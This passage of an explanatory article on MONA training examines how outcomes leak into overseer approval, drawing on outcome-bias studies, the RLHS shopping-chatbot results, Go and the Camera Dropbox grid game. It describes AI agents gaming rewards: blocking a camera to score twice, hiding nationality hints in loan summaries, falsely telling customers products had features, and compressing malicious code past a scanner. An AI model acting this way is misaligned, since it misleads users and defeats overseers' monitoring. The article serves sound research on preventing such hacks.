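The objection is therefore partly right. MONA is mainly meant to prevent hacks that nobody can recognise, and it protects against these only if the payoff stays out of the score. But a rule about what counts as a reason for approval can keep it out, so the overseer may know the payoff as long as they don't use it.

Following such a rule could lead to worse results. Filan gave the example of an AI system that proposes a strange business plan, which a simulator predicts will do very well. A sceptical overseer who marks the plan down may be rejecting a good one, and the business will do worse. The overseer would also have to keep ignoring a simulator whose forecasts had repeatedly been right. People might find that difficult, especially if their employer judged them by how well the agent performed.

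Another commenter under the blog post outlined a way to build the rule into training. A human rater would see a problem, an intended solution, the agent's reasoning so far and two possible next steps, and choose the better step while AI debaters argued for each side. The rater would be instructed to value clarity as well as progress, and to rank a leap they couldn't follow below several clear steps to the same conclusion, even if the leap was correct. A judge model would learn to imitate the rater, and its scores would train the model that supplies the approval.

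The labels in this scheme come from what a person found convincing, not from the final answer. But one of the commenter's examples of a useful argument for the debaters is that an incorrect step still brings the agent closer to the final answer. A rater who simply believed this claim, without following the explanation, would be approving the step based on a forecast rather than their own understanding of it.

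## How outcomes reach human overseers through hindsight and experience

Outcomes can affect human overseers' scores even without a market, a simulator or a trained model. A rater may already know how the task ended, or remember how similar tasks ended. The rater may also follow instructions that a developer kept because they gave good results. Psychologists have measured how knowing an outcome affects people's judgments, though not for raters of AI agents. The claims about memory and instructions rest mostly on argument.

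### Scoring a step after seeing the result

Suppose a developer has raters review each whole episode after it ends and score each step in turn. The raters know the result before they score the first step, and research on how people judge decisions suggests they would struggle to ignore it.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 short accounts of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation. It would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same facts in both versions. Across seven such pairs,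 success raised the rating by 0.70. Each student saw both versions of every case, and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it, so the true effect may be larger.

Baron and Hershey call this outcome bias. The result changes how people judge a decision even when they know everything relevant that the decision maker knew. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated a different error, hindsight bias, in 1975. People who learn that something happened overestimate how likely it would have seemed beforehand. Baron and Hershey stated the 8% risk to keep hindsight bias out of their results. Someone rating an AI agent's actions would seldom have such a figure, so both biases could affect the score.

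Outcome bias may arise partly from attention, since a death on the operating table makes the risk of surgery stand out. In a second experiment, with 41 people, good outcomes led participants to give more weight to the reasons for a physician's decision to operate. Baron and Hershey found no such shift for decisions by patients or about medical tests, but outcome bias appeared there too.

They also tested gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel, where the decision maker could not have known anything extra. On a scale from −30 to 30, people gave 7.5 to a man who turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300 if he won, and −6.5 if he lost. When someone declined a gamble, ratings of that choice were about 5 points lower if the gamble would have paid off.

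In the last experiment, students responded worse to a classmate who reasoned better but lost. Each of 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for them both, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one condition, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has fewer reds, but not after a red card. Yet when the classmate drew red both times, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate keep choosing and one became less willing. When the classmate drew black both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

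A developer can't rely on raters to report whether the result influenced them. After the first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight students whether outcomes should affect the ratings. Seven said they should not, but all seven showed the bias. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successes higher. In the card experiment, only one student who showed the bias mentioned the result when explaining their opinion of the classmate.

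Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient made the decision, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90. Both effects are large relative to the spread of individual ratings (Cohen's $d$ of 1.10 and 0.77). They are also larger than in 1988, but Aiyer and colleagues warn that the change of design makes the two studies hard to compare. This is the only replication listed in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in the open-science group FORRT's catalogue of repeated studies.

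Only 44 of the participants said that they definitely or probably should not consider the outcome. These 44 still rated successes higher than failures (1.71 versus 0.96), although the size of the effect is uncertain with so few people. Most of the others thought the outcome should count, unlike the students in 1988. A developer who hires raters online may therefore need to tell them to disregard the outcome, but the ratings from these 44 suggest that this instruction would not be enough.

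Neither study included people who saw no outcome, so we can't tell whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. This matters little for training, which responds to differences between scores. To see the effect on training, suppose a rater gives an action a score of $J$ on its merits and adds $b$ if the episode succeeds. If the action succeeds with probability $p$, its average score is

$$J + b\,p$$

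In the surgery case, $p$ was the same in both versions because the decision was the same. The bias was unfair to the unlucky physician but did not favour any course of action. In training, actions differ in their chances of success, so the bias favours those that succeed more often.

In the loan task, a fair summary leads to the right decision about 70% of the time, while a perfectly informative slant could do so every time. If raters had the same bias as the people who judged the physician, $b$ would be 1.36. The slanted summary would then gain $1.36 \times (1.0 - 0.7)$, or about 0.41 points on the seven-point scale, and training would favour it unless raters marked it down for the slant by more than that. The 1.36 comes from judgements of surgery, and nobody seems to have measured $b$ for people who rate AI agents.

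Using the outcome to judge a decision is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey accept that the outcome can be good evidence when the decision maker knew something that the judge does not, as an AI agent often will. Suppose an overseer sees a puzzlingly gloomy summary, followed by a rejection that proves correct. The overseer might correctly infer that the agent had noticed something about the applicant, in this case that she was English. A rational rater can therefore cause outcome leakage as easily as a biased one. In both cases the approval causally depends on the result, and hiding the result until the rater has given a score would prevent this.

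### Learning from earlier episodes

An overseer who can't see the current result may still remember earlier ones. Baron and Hershey give the example of a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards, where each draw gives you a little information about the next. An overseer who scores summaries every day and later hears how the decisions turned out learns the same way.

Suppose the overseer reads each loan application and its summary, gives a score before anyone makes the decision, and learns the results at the end of the week. Over several months, the decision proves correct for 70 of 100 neutral summaries and 90 of 100 slanted ones. These figures are invented, and they assume that the agent already slants some summaries while exploring. After ten of each kind, the overseer would have seen about seven correct decisions with neutral summaries and nine with slanted ones, a difference that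 could easily be luck. After 100 of each, the gap is more than three times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so an attentive overseer would probably notice that slanted summaries lead to correct decisions more often.

The overseer need not know why slanted summaries succeed. They might think the summaries are more decisive or more thorough about risks, and they could even be right, but the summaries succeed because their tone varies with nationality.

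An overseer who only had a general liking for decisive summaries would not teach the agent this hack, because they would reward gloomy and cheerful summaries equally, whoever the applicant was. But gloomy summaries of Welsh applicants would keep leading to wrong rejections, and cheerful summaries of English applicants to wrong approvals. With enough cases, the overseer could learn to sense which tone suits which applicant without consciously thinking about nationality, and their approval would then reward the hidden signal.

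Requiring overseers to approve only steps whose usefulness they can explain would protect less against hindsight and experience than it does against a prediction market. An overseer can refuse to use a market price because it is a separate number, but experience changes which steps seem sensible to them. An overseer with a plausible explanation may therefore believe that they are following the rule.

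Refusing to learn from results would also limit what AI systems could be used for. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can "sign off on that decision and see if it has good consequences", or they can refuse and permanently rule out many things the system could do. If they sign off and the accelerator works, they will probably be quicker to approve the next design they don't understand.

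Alignment researchers have debated whether overseers can do without evidence from past outcomes. People often know that something works long before they know why, as doctors have with many drugs. An overseer who ignored such knowledge would reject many useful actions, and the resulting agent might be less capable than one whose developers were less strict. But an overseer can't tell from a good record how an action succeeded. The agent may have learned things the overseer hasn't, including why the action only appears to have worked. This danger remains even if the overseer never sees the outcome of the action being scored.

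One objection is that people run the same risk when they make decisions for themselves. For example, a network administrator with an unreliable attack detector might try several defences, one of which happens to stop the detector from detecting attacks. The records then show no attacks, so the administrator uses that defence everywhere.

The objection is right that the mistake doesn't require an AI agent. But an administrator might try half a dozen defences, while RL can try many thousands of actions and reinforce those that score slightly better. A wider search is more likely to include an action that fools the detector. If the overseer has learned to trust actions that don't set off the detector, they will approve that one too.

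The agent still has no incentive to influence the overseer's future judgments. If a slanted summary in one episode makes the overseer fonder of slanted summaries a month later, myopic training does not credit the earlier action for that change. Farquhar and colleagues' theorem about later states therefore still holds within each episode. The leak comes from the overseer, whose standards drift towards whatever earned reward in the past, and training then teaches the agent to meet those standards.

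### Choosing the approval procedure by its results

Raters who never learn how any episode ended may still follow instructions chosen by someone who did. Suppose a developer writes 16 versions of the loan monitor's instructions, trains an agent with each, and keeps the version whose agent earns the most reward from its loan decisions. Under one version, the monitor gives higher scores to summaries that describe the applicant's "background". The agent trained with it starts hinting at nationality, the decision step learns to use the hints, and the reward rises above the 0.4 that a fair agent can earn. A developer who looks only at the reward will keep this version. The monitor still scores each summary from its text alone, but the developer has used past outcomes to choose its scoring criteria.

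The idea that outcomes can leak through a developer's choices is an inference from the definition, not a claim in the MONA paper. The paper comes closest to it when discussing patching, which Farquhar and colleagues say works only if someone can recognise the bad behaviour, fix the reward without breaking the agent, and replace the old agent, all before serious harm occurs.

Patching and selection by reward both use the results of training to change the approval, but they have opposite effects on hacks. People patch the approval after judging that the agent behaved badly. Selection by reward needs no such judgement, and it favours versions of the approval that permit hacks, because a successful hack raises the reward. A team that did both would tend to remove the hacks it noticed and keep the ones it missed. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar point about training an agent against a weak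 monitor, which they compare to breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

Some tuning by results is hard to avoid. When the MONA team decided that the loan task didn't need a rater for completeness, they presumably relied at least partly on how the agent performed, and the decision looks harmless. Developers may also change an approval procedure after a run that failed by chance. Aiyer and colleagues mention evidence that basketball coaches are similarly more likely to revise their strategy after a loss.

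This route carries much less information than ordinary reward does. Choosing one of $k$ versions conveys at most $\log_2 k$ bits, where one bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Ten rounds of choosing among 16 versions therefore convey at most

$$10 \times \log_2 16 = 40 \text{ bits}$$

The reward for a loan decision is either +1 or −1, so it conveys at most one bit per episode. Forty episodes of ordinary RL could convey as much information as the developer's choices do in all ten rounds.

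| Feedback from outcomes | Most information it can convey |
|---|---|
| One choice among 16 versions | 4 bits |
| Ten rounds of choosing among 16 | 40 bits |
| An automated search with 1,000 such rounds | 4,000 bits |
| Loan rewards from 10,000 episodes | 10,000 bits |

The 40-bit limit assumes that the developer uses the results only to decide which version to keep. A developer who also reads the transcripts and writes new instructions in response can pass on much more information. A program that automatically rewrites and tests the instructions could also bring the total much closer to that of ordinary RL (third row).

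Even a few bits can cause a lot of harm, because a single bit is enough to choose between instructions that reward hints about nationality and instructions that penalise them. But 40 bits are too few to specify an elaborate scheme from scratch. If the developer only chooses among finished versions, at least one of them must already encourage the hack or leave room for it. The danger depends on both what the versions reward and how many choices the developer makes.

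### Whether an overseer could judge without experience

If an overseer favours slanted summaries only because earlier ones worked, that meets the definition of outcome leakage. The dependence on outcomes is predictive, and it counts even though the results came from other episodes, because the overseer is using them to forecast this one.

Experience can also teach an overseer why outcomes happen. A lender might see many borrowers with irregular incomes miss payments, and come to understand that they have nothing to fall back on in a bad month. If the lender later marks down a summary for leaving out an irregular income, the score comes from that understanding, and the approval is insulated even though outcomes taught the lender what to look for. An overseer's judgement will usually mix explanations like this with habits they can't explain.

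The developer's choice of instructions is harder to classify. If the developer kept the instructions only because they led to more reward, the scores follow outcomes for a reason that nobody has examined. This can happen even when the rater's own judgement looks insulated because the rater understands the instructions, agrees with them and makes no forecast. It seems better to count this as leakage, though usually a weak form. Otherwise, a developer could automatically search thousands of scoring rules, keep the one that best predicted reward, and call the result insulated.

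Insulated approval still requires an overseer with some experience of outcomes, because someone with none would have no basis for expecting one action to work better than another. The 8% risk in Baron and Hershey's surgery case is itself based on what happened to earlier patients. They treat that risk as a proper basis for judging the physician, and object only to letting this patient's death change the verdict. Similarly, MONA's ban on hindsight still lets an overseer use knowledge gained elsewhere.

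The source of the experience therefore matters. A loan officer who has spent years watching borrowers repay or default has learned from events that the agent could not have influenced and that are close to what a lender cares about. An overseer who learns from the agent's own episodes but sees only their recorded reward can mistake a hack for skill. But the loan officer's experience becomes less useful as the agent's actions become less familiar. For a new kind of action, the agent's own episodes may be the only experience available, and the overseer would have to investigate why they succeeded before relying on them.

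## Arguments for letting outcomes inform approval, and the replies

Keeping outcomes out of approval has a price, because people often find out that their judgement was wrong only when they see the results.

### Actions that only look good

An overseer who never learns how actions turn out can't correct a mistaken idea of what works, so training keeps pushing the agent towards actions the overseer wrongly approves of. The commenter who asked about computer-operating agents under Farquhar and colleagues' blog post raised this problem with an imagined training run of a trillion small actions. Three models would speculate about whether each action was wise, with one arguing for it, one arguing against it and one judging. The judge's verdict would be the reward. The commenter expected the agent to learn actions that fooled the judge and accomplished nothing.

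One respondent, apparently Shah, doubted that an agent of modest ability would do this. An overseer who wrongly approved clicking the "Menu" link in the restaurant example would see the episode's history at the next step and approve going back. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but not useless. This correction doesn't leak anything, because the overseer uses the result of the first click only to score the second. But it works only for mistakes that show up while the agent is still working, so it can't fix bad investment advice if the losses come a year later.

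Another reply was that an agent can fool a person more easily about the result of a weeks-long task than about a single step, so anyone worried about judges being fooled should worry more about outcome-based training. That seems right for results that are hard to check, such as a long research report, but wrong for easily checked ones, such as whether a program runs.

A simple calculation, which doesn't come from the discussion, suggests when each side is right. Suppose an action's approval is its real usefulness plus an error by the overseer, and the two vary independently along bell curves with typical sizes $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_e$. If an action's approval is $A$ points above average, its usefulness is above average by an expected

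$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, A$$

If the overseer's errors follow a bell curve and are as large as the real differences between actions, half of any extra approval reflects real usefulness on average, so an agent that earns more approval still becomes more useful. But if a few actions fool the overseer completely, the errors no longer follow a bell curve, and the agent may well find one of those actions during a long training run.

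MONA doesn't exclude outcomes entirely, either. In the Test-driven Development and loan tasks, the last step still earned reward for its actual result. MONA only prevents that result from raising the previous step's reward.

The experiments offer some evidence that approval of this kind can improve an agent. Another commenter asked how MONA would compare with letting the overseer model choose the actions itself. The agent might just copy the overseer's preferences, learn impressive but useless actions, or find good actions that the overseer wouldn't have thought of. A reply argued for the last of these, because true performance rose during training in both language-model tasks. The loan task is the better evidence because its agent and monitor started as the same model, whereas in the programming task only the agent was told to program badly. The reply also acknowledged that some of the feedback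 came from code tests and loan labels rather than a model's opinion. The experiments therefore show that an agent can improve when real results train its last step and approval trains the earlier one, but not that approval alone would be enough.

### Hindsight and false promises

Chatbots provide a larger body of evidence. Most are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of replies supply the reward. Lindner told Filan that RLHF as currently done "is kind of MONA already", because developers typically optimise a single response. The rater usually scores the reply without seeing what the user later does with it.

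Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *RLHS* that this can teach a chatbot to mislead people. They trained chatbots to advise simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot sees a table listing the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer needs one of these features, such as 8K resolution in a television, but can't see any of them. After asking the chatbot, the customer buys one product or none.

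A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the judge. As the judge, it picked the conversation with the better service from each pair, which gave 10,000 training examples for each task. In the standard version, the judge chose right after the customer's decision. In the hindsight version, a model first simulated what happened next, for example whether the television turned out to have 8K resolution, and the judge saw the simulated outcome before choosing. Liang and colleagues call this method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

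They measured how well the customer really did with a separate score, the true utility:

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the required feature} \\ p_{\min}/p & \text{if it has the feature} \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the price paid and $p_{\min}$ is the lowest price among the available products with the feature. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, a small chatbot, on the shopping task. Liang and colleagues rescaled the satisfaction ratings to run from −1 to 1.

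| Feedback used in training | Customer's rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback were very happy with it, but they mostly bought the wrong product. In one example, it said that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none had it.

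Liang and colleagues then tested a similar pair of chatbots on 200 people. Both groups were about equally satisfied at first, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 to the other. After buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second. The participants tested only the finished chatbots, and all the training feedback came from the simulated judge.

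A judge who hasn't seen the outcome has to predict it, and the chatbot's claims influence that prediction, so exaggeration raises the rating. In the hindsight version, the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed about the product, so exaggerating no longer raises the rating. Even an inaccurate simulation helps, because the chatbot can't skew the simulation's errors in its own favour.

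Liang and colleagues also prove that longer hindsight brings feedback closer to the ideal. If the judge sees $N$ steps of what follows, the unseen remainder can change the comparison between two conversations by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 after 20 steps and about 0.05 after 50. Farquhar and colleagues' theorem about incentives points in the opposite direction, since each further step that the judge sees is another state the agent has a reason to control. The two results differ because Liang and colleagues' proof uses rewards that reflect what the person really wants, while MONA is for cases where the recorded reward may be wrong.

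Farquhar and colleagues reply in their paper that using hindsight to fix flattery makes multi-step hacks possible, as their loan roll-out did. For future systems far more capable than humans, they think it safer to keep outcomes out of approval and deal with flattery by other means, such as scalable oversight (methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided).

The two sets of experiments are compatible, because hindsight helped in the shopping task, where the outcome was a good measure, and did harm in the loan task, where it wasn't. The shopping customer wanted to know whether a television had 8K resolution, and the chatbot could change neither the television nor the customer's requirement. In the loan task, the label rewarded the use of nationality, which the researchers wanted to prevent. The shopping episodes were too short and simple to test whether hindsight would encourage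 a hack that needs several steps.

Liang and colleagues changed both when the judge gave feedback and what the judge knew. An overseer who could check the product table would have caught the false claim about 8K before anyone bought anything, and that approval would have been insulated from the outcome. They don't seem to have tested such an overseer. If it worked as well as hindsight, the experiment would support better-informed overseers rather than the use of outcomes.

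The benefit for flattery also looks small. A separate test measured how far a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, where lower is better. The score was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after training with hindsight. Hindsight training improved average accuracy on tests of made-up content more, from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate feedback. The peer-reviewed paper, by Liang and colleagues, appeared in an Association for Computational Linguistics collection in July 2026.

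### Strategies that nobody foresees

Insulating approval from outcomes can also keep an agent from learning good strategies that no overseer foresees. Farquhar and colleagues give AlphaGo's move 37 as an example, and say that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. An overseer who waited for the game to finish before judging the move could credit it with the win, and this would do no harm in Go because winning is the goal.

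A better overseer could recover part of the loss without using outcomes. Filan guessed that a strong amateur's estimate of the position would not have favoured move 37, but that a top professional's estimate in March 2016 might have. He thought a little look-ahead would often be enough for the stranger opening moves.

Farquhar and colleagues' Theorem C.4 seems to offer a firmer answer. It guarantees that MONA does at least as well as the expert whose values supply the approval. Write $V_\pi(s)$ for the reward that the expert, $\pi$, would expect from state $s$ onwards. The MONA policy, $\pi'$, always picks the action with the highest $Q_\pi$, the total reward to expect if the expert takes over from the next state, $s'$. Leaving out discounting, the proof is a chain of inequalities:

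$$V_\pi(s) \le Q_\pi(s,\pi'(s)) = \mathbb{E}\big[r^I + V_\pi(s')\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[r^I + Q_\pi(s',\pi'(s'))\big] \le \dots \le V_{\pi'}(s)$$

The first inequality holds because $\pi'$ could have picked the expert's own action. The same reasoning applies in every later state, until $\pi'$ has played the whole episode. Farquhar and colleagues describe MONA as a one-step improvement on the expert, and imitation as a "0-step" improvement.

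A hypothetical Go position shows what this gains and gives up. If the expert plays on from here, the expert wins 50% of the time after the usual move and 54% after an odd-looking one. After a brilliant move, a champion would win 70% of the time, but the expert would win only 45% because the expert can't follow it up. An agent that imitates the expert wins 50% of its games from this position. A MONA agent passes over the brilliant move and plays the odd-looking one, winning at least 54% because it may also improve on the expert's later moves.

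The theorem offers limited support for insulated approval because it assumes that the approval is the expert's exact value. The expert in this example thinks the odd-looking move is a mistake and would never have guessed 54%. The obvious way to find that number is to have the expert play many games from the position, which is an overseer roll-out. The guarantee is therefore easiest to obtain when outcomes have already informed the approval.

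Suppose the approval comes from the expert's judgement instead, and each estimate is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$. The action that looks best can then be up to $2\varepsilon$ worse than the expert's own choice. Over $n$ actions, a standard extension of the proof, which isn't in the paper, gives only

$$V_{\pi'}(s) \ge V_\pi(s) - 2\varepsilon n$$

A Go player makes about 100 moves in a game. If each estimate of the chance of winning is off by up to one percentage point, the guarantee falls by 200 points and no longer guarantees anything. To keep the possible loss within 10 points, the errors would have to stay below a twentieth of a point. This is the worst case, in which the errors mislead the agent at every move. An agent with imperfect approval could still surpass its overseer, but that would be because people judge moves better than they invent them, which the theorem doesn't establish.

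Lindner hoped that MONA could go well beyond human ability and produce systems good enough for work such as automating alignment research, but he didn't claim that it could match everything outcome-based training might achieve with a well-specified reward. Farquhar and colleagues say the choice between the two methods depends on how much good or harm an unfamiliar strategy could do, and on how likely training is to find each kind. In Go, a strange strategy can at worst lose a game, so the case for using outcomes is strongest there, but it is weak evidence for using them with an agent that runs a company.

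Economists have described a similar loss among human experts. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) models experts who care about their careers, and distinguishes information about an expert's action from information about its consequence. When the employer can observe the action, the expert has an incentive to ignore useful private information and do what people would expect of an able expert. Prat shows that this conformity leads to worse decisions and makes it harder for the employer to judge the expert's ability afterwards. The harm arises only under certain conditions on the expert's information, and Prat also finds that observing actions and observing consequences can complement each other. An AI agent that earns approval for sensible-looking steps could conform too, although it responds to a score rather than to career concerns. MONA is designed to produce some of this conformity,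 and it lets the agent explain its reasons first, which Prat's expert may have no credible way to do.

### Whether approval differs from reward

Richard Ngo's 2020 essay against myopic training raised a more basic doubt. As Filan explained the argument, a person approves an action by imagining what will follow and rating that. Approval would then be a forecast of reward, with the same faults. Perfect approval also can't be easier to give than perfect reward, because someone who could give it for every action could use it to build a perfect reward, at least when there are only a few actions to choose from.

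One reply is that people don't always judge actions by forecasting their outcomes. Most people reject killing one patient to give five others organs, and they do so without working out the consequences. Another reply is that all feedback is imperfect, and small errors in a reward can make a disastrous plan score highly, but errors of that size in approval probably won't. An agent rewarded for every berry it collects has a reason to seize other people's land, but an overseer who slightly overrates berries would still disapprove of the first step towards seizing it.

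The dispute also concerned what the overseer knows. Suppose an agent emails a supplier to ask for a discount. In ordinary RL, the overseer can leave the email unscored and reward the agent when a good answer arrives, and the algorithm then assigns credit to the email. In short-sighted training, the overseer must score the email itself, which seems like a disadvantage. Some defenders of short-sighted training replied that a fair comparison gives both overseers the same information. If the overseer in ordinary RL can wait for the supplier's answer, the overseer in short-sighted training can too, and would then score the email knowing how it turned out.

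MONA's ban on hindsight rules out this defence. The overseer has to score the email before the answer arrives, so the critics are right that the method gives up performance for safety. But the ban also makes approval clearly different from reward. Without it, approval could simply be the sum of the later rewards, errors included, so the argument about small errors is much stronger with the ban.

A reply under Farquhar and colleagues' blog post treats two choices as partly independent, whether feedback comes from the process or the outcome, and whether training passes rewards backwards in time. The loan experiments cover three of the four combinations:

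| Source of the summary's own score | Training uses only that score | Training also credits the summary with the decision's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor, without the outcome | MONA: decisions ignore nationality | Ordinary RL: decisions use nationality |
| A roll-out to the end of the episode | Leaky approval: decisions use nationality | Not reported |

Under the equal-information defence, the lower row would be acceptable as long as both methods used it. But the experiments suggest that short-sighted training protects against the hack only in the upper row.

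The ban doesn't fully settle the dispute, because accurate forecasts can still bring reward back into approval. Farquhar and colleagues also note a warning in Ngo's essay that an agent might learn to plan for itself regardless of what the training rewarded. They accept this risk, and letting outcomes inform approval would not remove it.

### Whether present systems need insulation

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA to train the systems of that time. They considered those systems too weak, and their uses too low-stakes, to justify the loss of performance. They thought developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm, and recommended more monitoring as the first response. A reply to the blog post added that there was little serious reward hacking at the time, let alone the multi-step kind.

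Farquhar and colleagues make an exception for any safety property for which even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. Their example is an agent that learns to make money by sending malicious code. A basic scanner would probably catch the code. But if the developer uses the scanner's result as part of the reward in ordinary RL, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra approval, even from an overseer who had never thought about compression. They therefore warn developers of current systems not to combine a monitor's score with full-length RL unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning.

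The remark about how little hacking there was is now more out of date than the reasoning behind the advice. In June 2025, Lindner told Filan that developers had become better at multi-step RL on language models and were building far more agents, which gives multi-step hacks more opportunity to arise. But a report of an agent gaming its reward doesn't by itself show that the advice is out of date. If ordinary monitoring caught the behaviour and the developer fixed the reward, the case fits what Farquhar and colleagues expected. If the hack took only one step, MONA wouldn't have helped. The reports that count against the advice are those in which a hack needed several steps and either went unnoticed, returned in disguise after a monitor had penalised it, or did serious damage before anyone could intervene.

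Developers may also have a reason to use insulated approval apart from preventing catastrophe. Using the result of a reliable check, such as a hidden set of tests for an agent's code, adds little risk when the agent can't influence the check. But in Test-driven Development, where the agent helps write the tests, ordinary RL produced worse code than MONA. For this reason, Lindner thought it plausible that MONA would improve real performance in the near term, even though the recorded reward would be lower.

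## Testing and limiting outcome dependence

Approval can be inaccurate, and it can depend on outcomes. Either fault can occur without the other, so developers have to measure them separately. Most published results on imperfect approval under MONA come from Camera Dropbox, the grid game in which an agent can block a camera and score twice, and they mainly measure inaccuracy.

### Noise and horizon in Camera Dropbox

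Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval to imitate overseers with poor foresight. They also varied the optimisation horizon from 1 step (MONA) to the full 50 (ordinary RL). Longer horizons led to more hacking. With noisier approval, the agent was less reliable and needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

In another run, the researchers set the approval to zero everywhere, and the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all. The step counts invented for the earlier Camera Dropbox example suggest why. The intended task takes 8 steps, so without approval, an agent that looks fewer than 8 steps ahead sees no reward. At horizons of 8 to 15, it does the intended task. Once a box is next to the hole, turning back to block the camera and push in both boxes takes 16 steps, so an agent that looks at least 16 steps ahead will prefer to do that. Accurate approval lets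 the agent do the intended task even at a horizon of 1, but it doesn't prevent the agent from blocking the camera at a horizon of 16, because training then counts both recorded points directly.

The longest safe horizon depends on how many steps the hack takes. In a version of the game with four semi-transparent boxes, Farquhar and colleagues varied how many boxes the agent needed to block the camera, from one to three. When it needed more boxes, training could use a longer horizon without teaching the hack. Outside a toy game, a developer won't know how many steps the worst hack takes, so they recommend a conservative estimate.

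Leakage is more dangerous than noise because it consistently biases approval in the same direction. Suppose a hack needs ten preparatory steps, and approval is so noisy that each step independently has an even chance of scoring higher than the honest alternative. The chance that all ten score higher is only 1 in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. If approval instead depends on the hack's payoff, that dependence can make all ten score higher.

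The approval in these experiments couldn't leak the wrong reward, because the policy behind it never pushes in a second box. The extra point was missing at every noise level. To test leakage, researchers could mix in the value of the policy that earns the most recorded reward, and raise its weight $w$ from zero. In the earlier example, pushing in a box next to the hole scores 0.99. Turning back scores 0.97 with the intended policy's values and 1.84 with the other policy's, so the mixture favours turning back when

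$$0.97(1-w) + 1.84\,w > 0.99 \qquad \text{or} \qquad w > \frac{0.02}{0.87} \approx 0.023$$

An agent trained with a weight just above 2.3% might hover beside the hole instead of going straight to the camera, because the next steps may need a higher weight. The researchers would therefore have to record delays as well as completed hacks. The experiment should take little work, because Farquhar and colleagues have released their code and the game is small enough to calculate both sets of values exactly.

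A test would benefit from including an agent that already hacks, since an agent that never hacks may not have tried to. Farquhar and colleagues used MONA with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular RL algorithm for neural networks, to make an agent unlearn its camera-blocking habit. They plotted the best of three runs, though the others looked similar.

Here too, the approval came from the intended policy. If it had come from the hacking policy's own values, Theorem C.4 suggests the agent would have kept the hack, because only hacking could match that policy's recorded reward.

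### Heath's pilot with learned approval

In March 2026, Heath, an independent researcher, published a small study that replaced the exact approval in Camera Dropbox with scores from trained models. Two simple classifiers looked at the time, the state and the action. One estimated the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of a hack, and the approval was the difference:

$$r^A = P(\text{intended}) - P(\text{hack})$$

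For comparison, Heath used data that Farquhar and colleagues had released from their own PPO runs.

| Training | Training steps | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL (released data) | About 1,000,000 | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval (released data) | About 1,000,000 | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best pilot run) | 1,536 | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The figures in the first two rows match what the original team reported, but they aren't an independent replication because Heath did not retrain those agents.

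The pilot runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, hundreds of times fewer than the originals. An episode can take 50 steps, so 1,536 steps is about 31 full-length episodes. An agent that rarely pushes in one box has had little chance to learn a hack that involves blocking a camera and pushing in two boxes. Heath acknowledges this, and also that most configurations ran with a single random seed. A better comparison would be ordinary RL stopped after 1,536 steps. If that agent didn't hack either, we couldn't attribute the zero in the last row to the approval.

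Another problem, which more training would not fix, is that one of the classifiers had learned to recognise the hack, unlike the overseers MONA is meant to help. Heath's approval depended on outcomes in that the classifiers predicted how an episode would turn out, but their training labels correctly distinguished intended behaviour from hacking. A model trained to predict the recorded reward would probably have learned to prefer the hack, since the hack earns more.

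The pilot therefore can't show that learned approval is safe, and Heath doesn't claim it does. The classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything coherent. The study's more lasting contribution may be its public code, which lets other researchers change the source of approval and train for longer. Heath discloses that language models helped write that code and run some of the experiments, so an independent rerun would be useful.

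### A paired test for human raters

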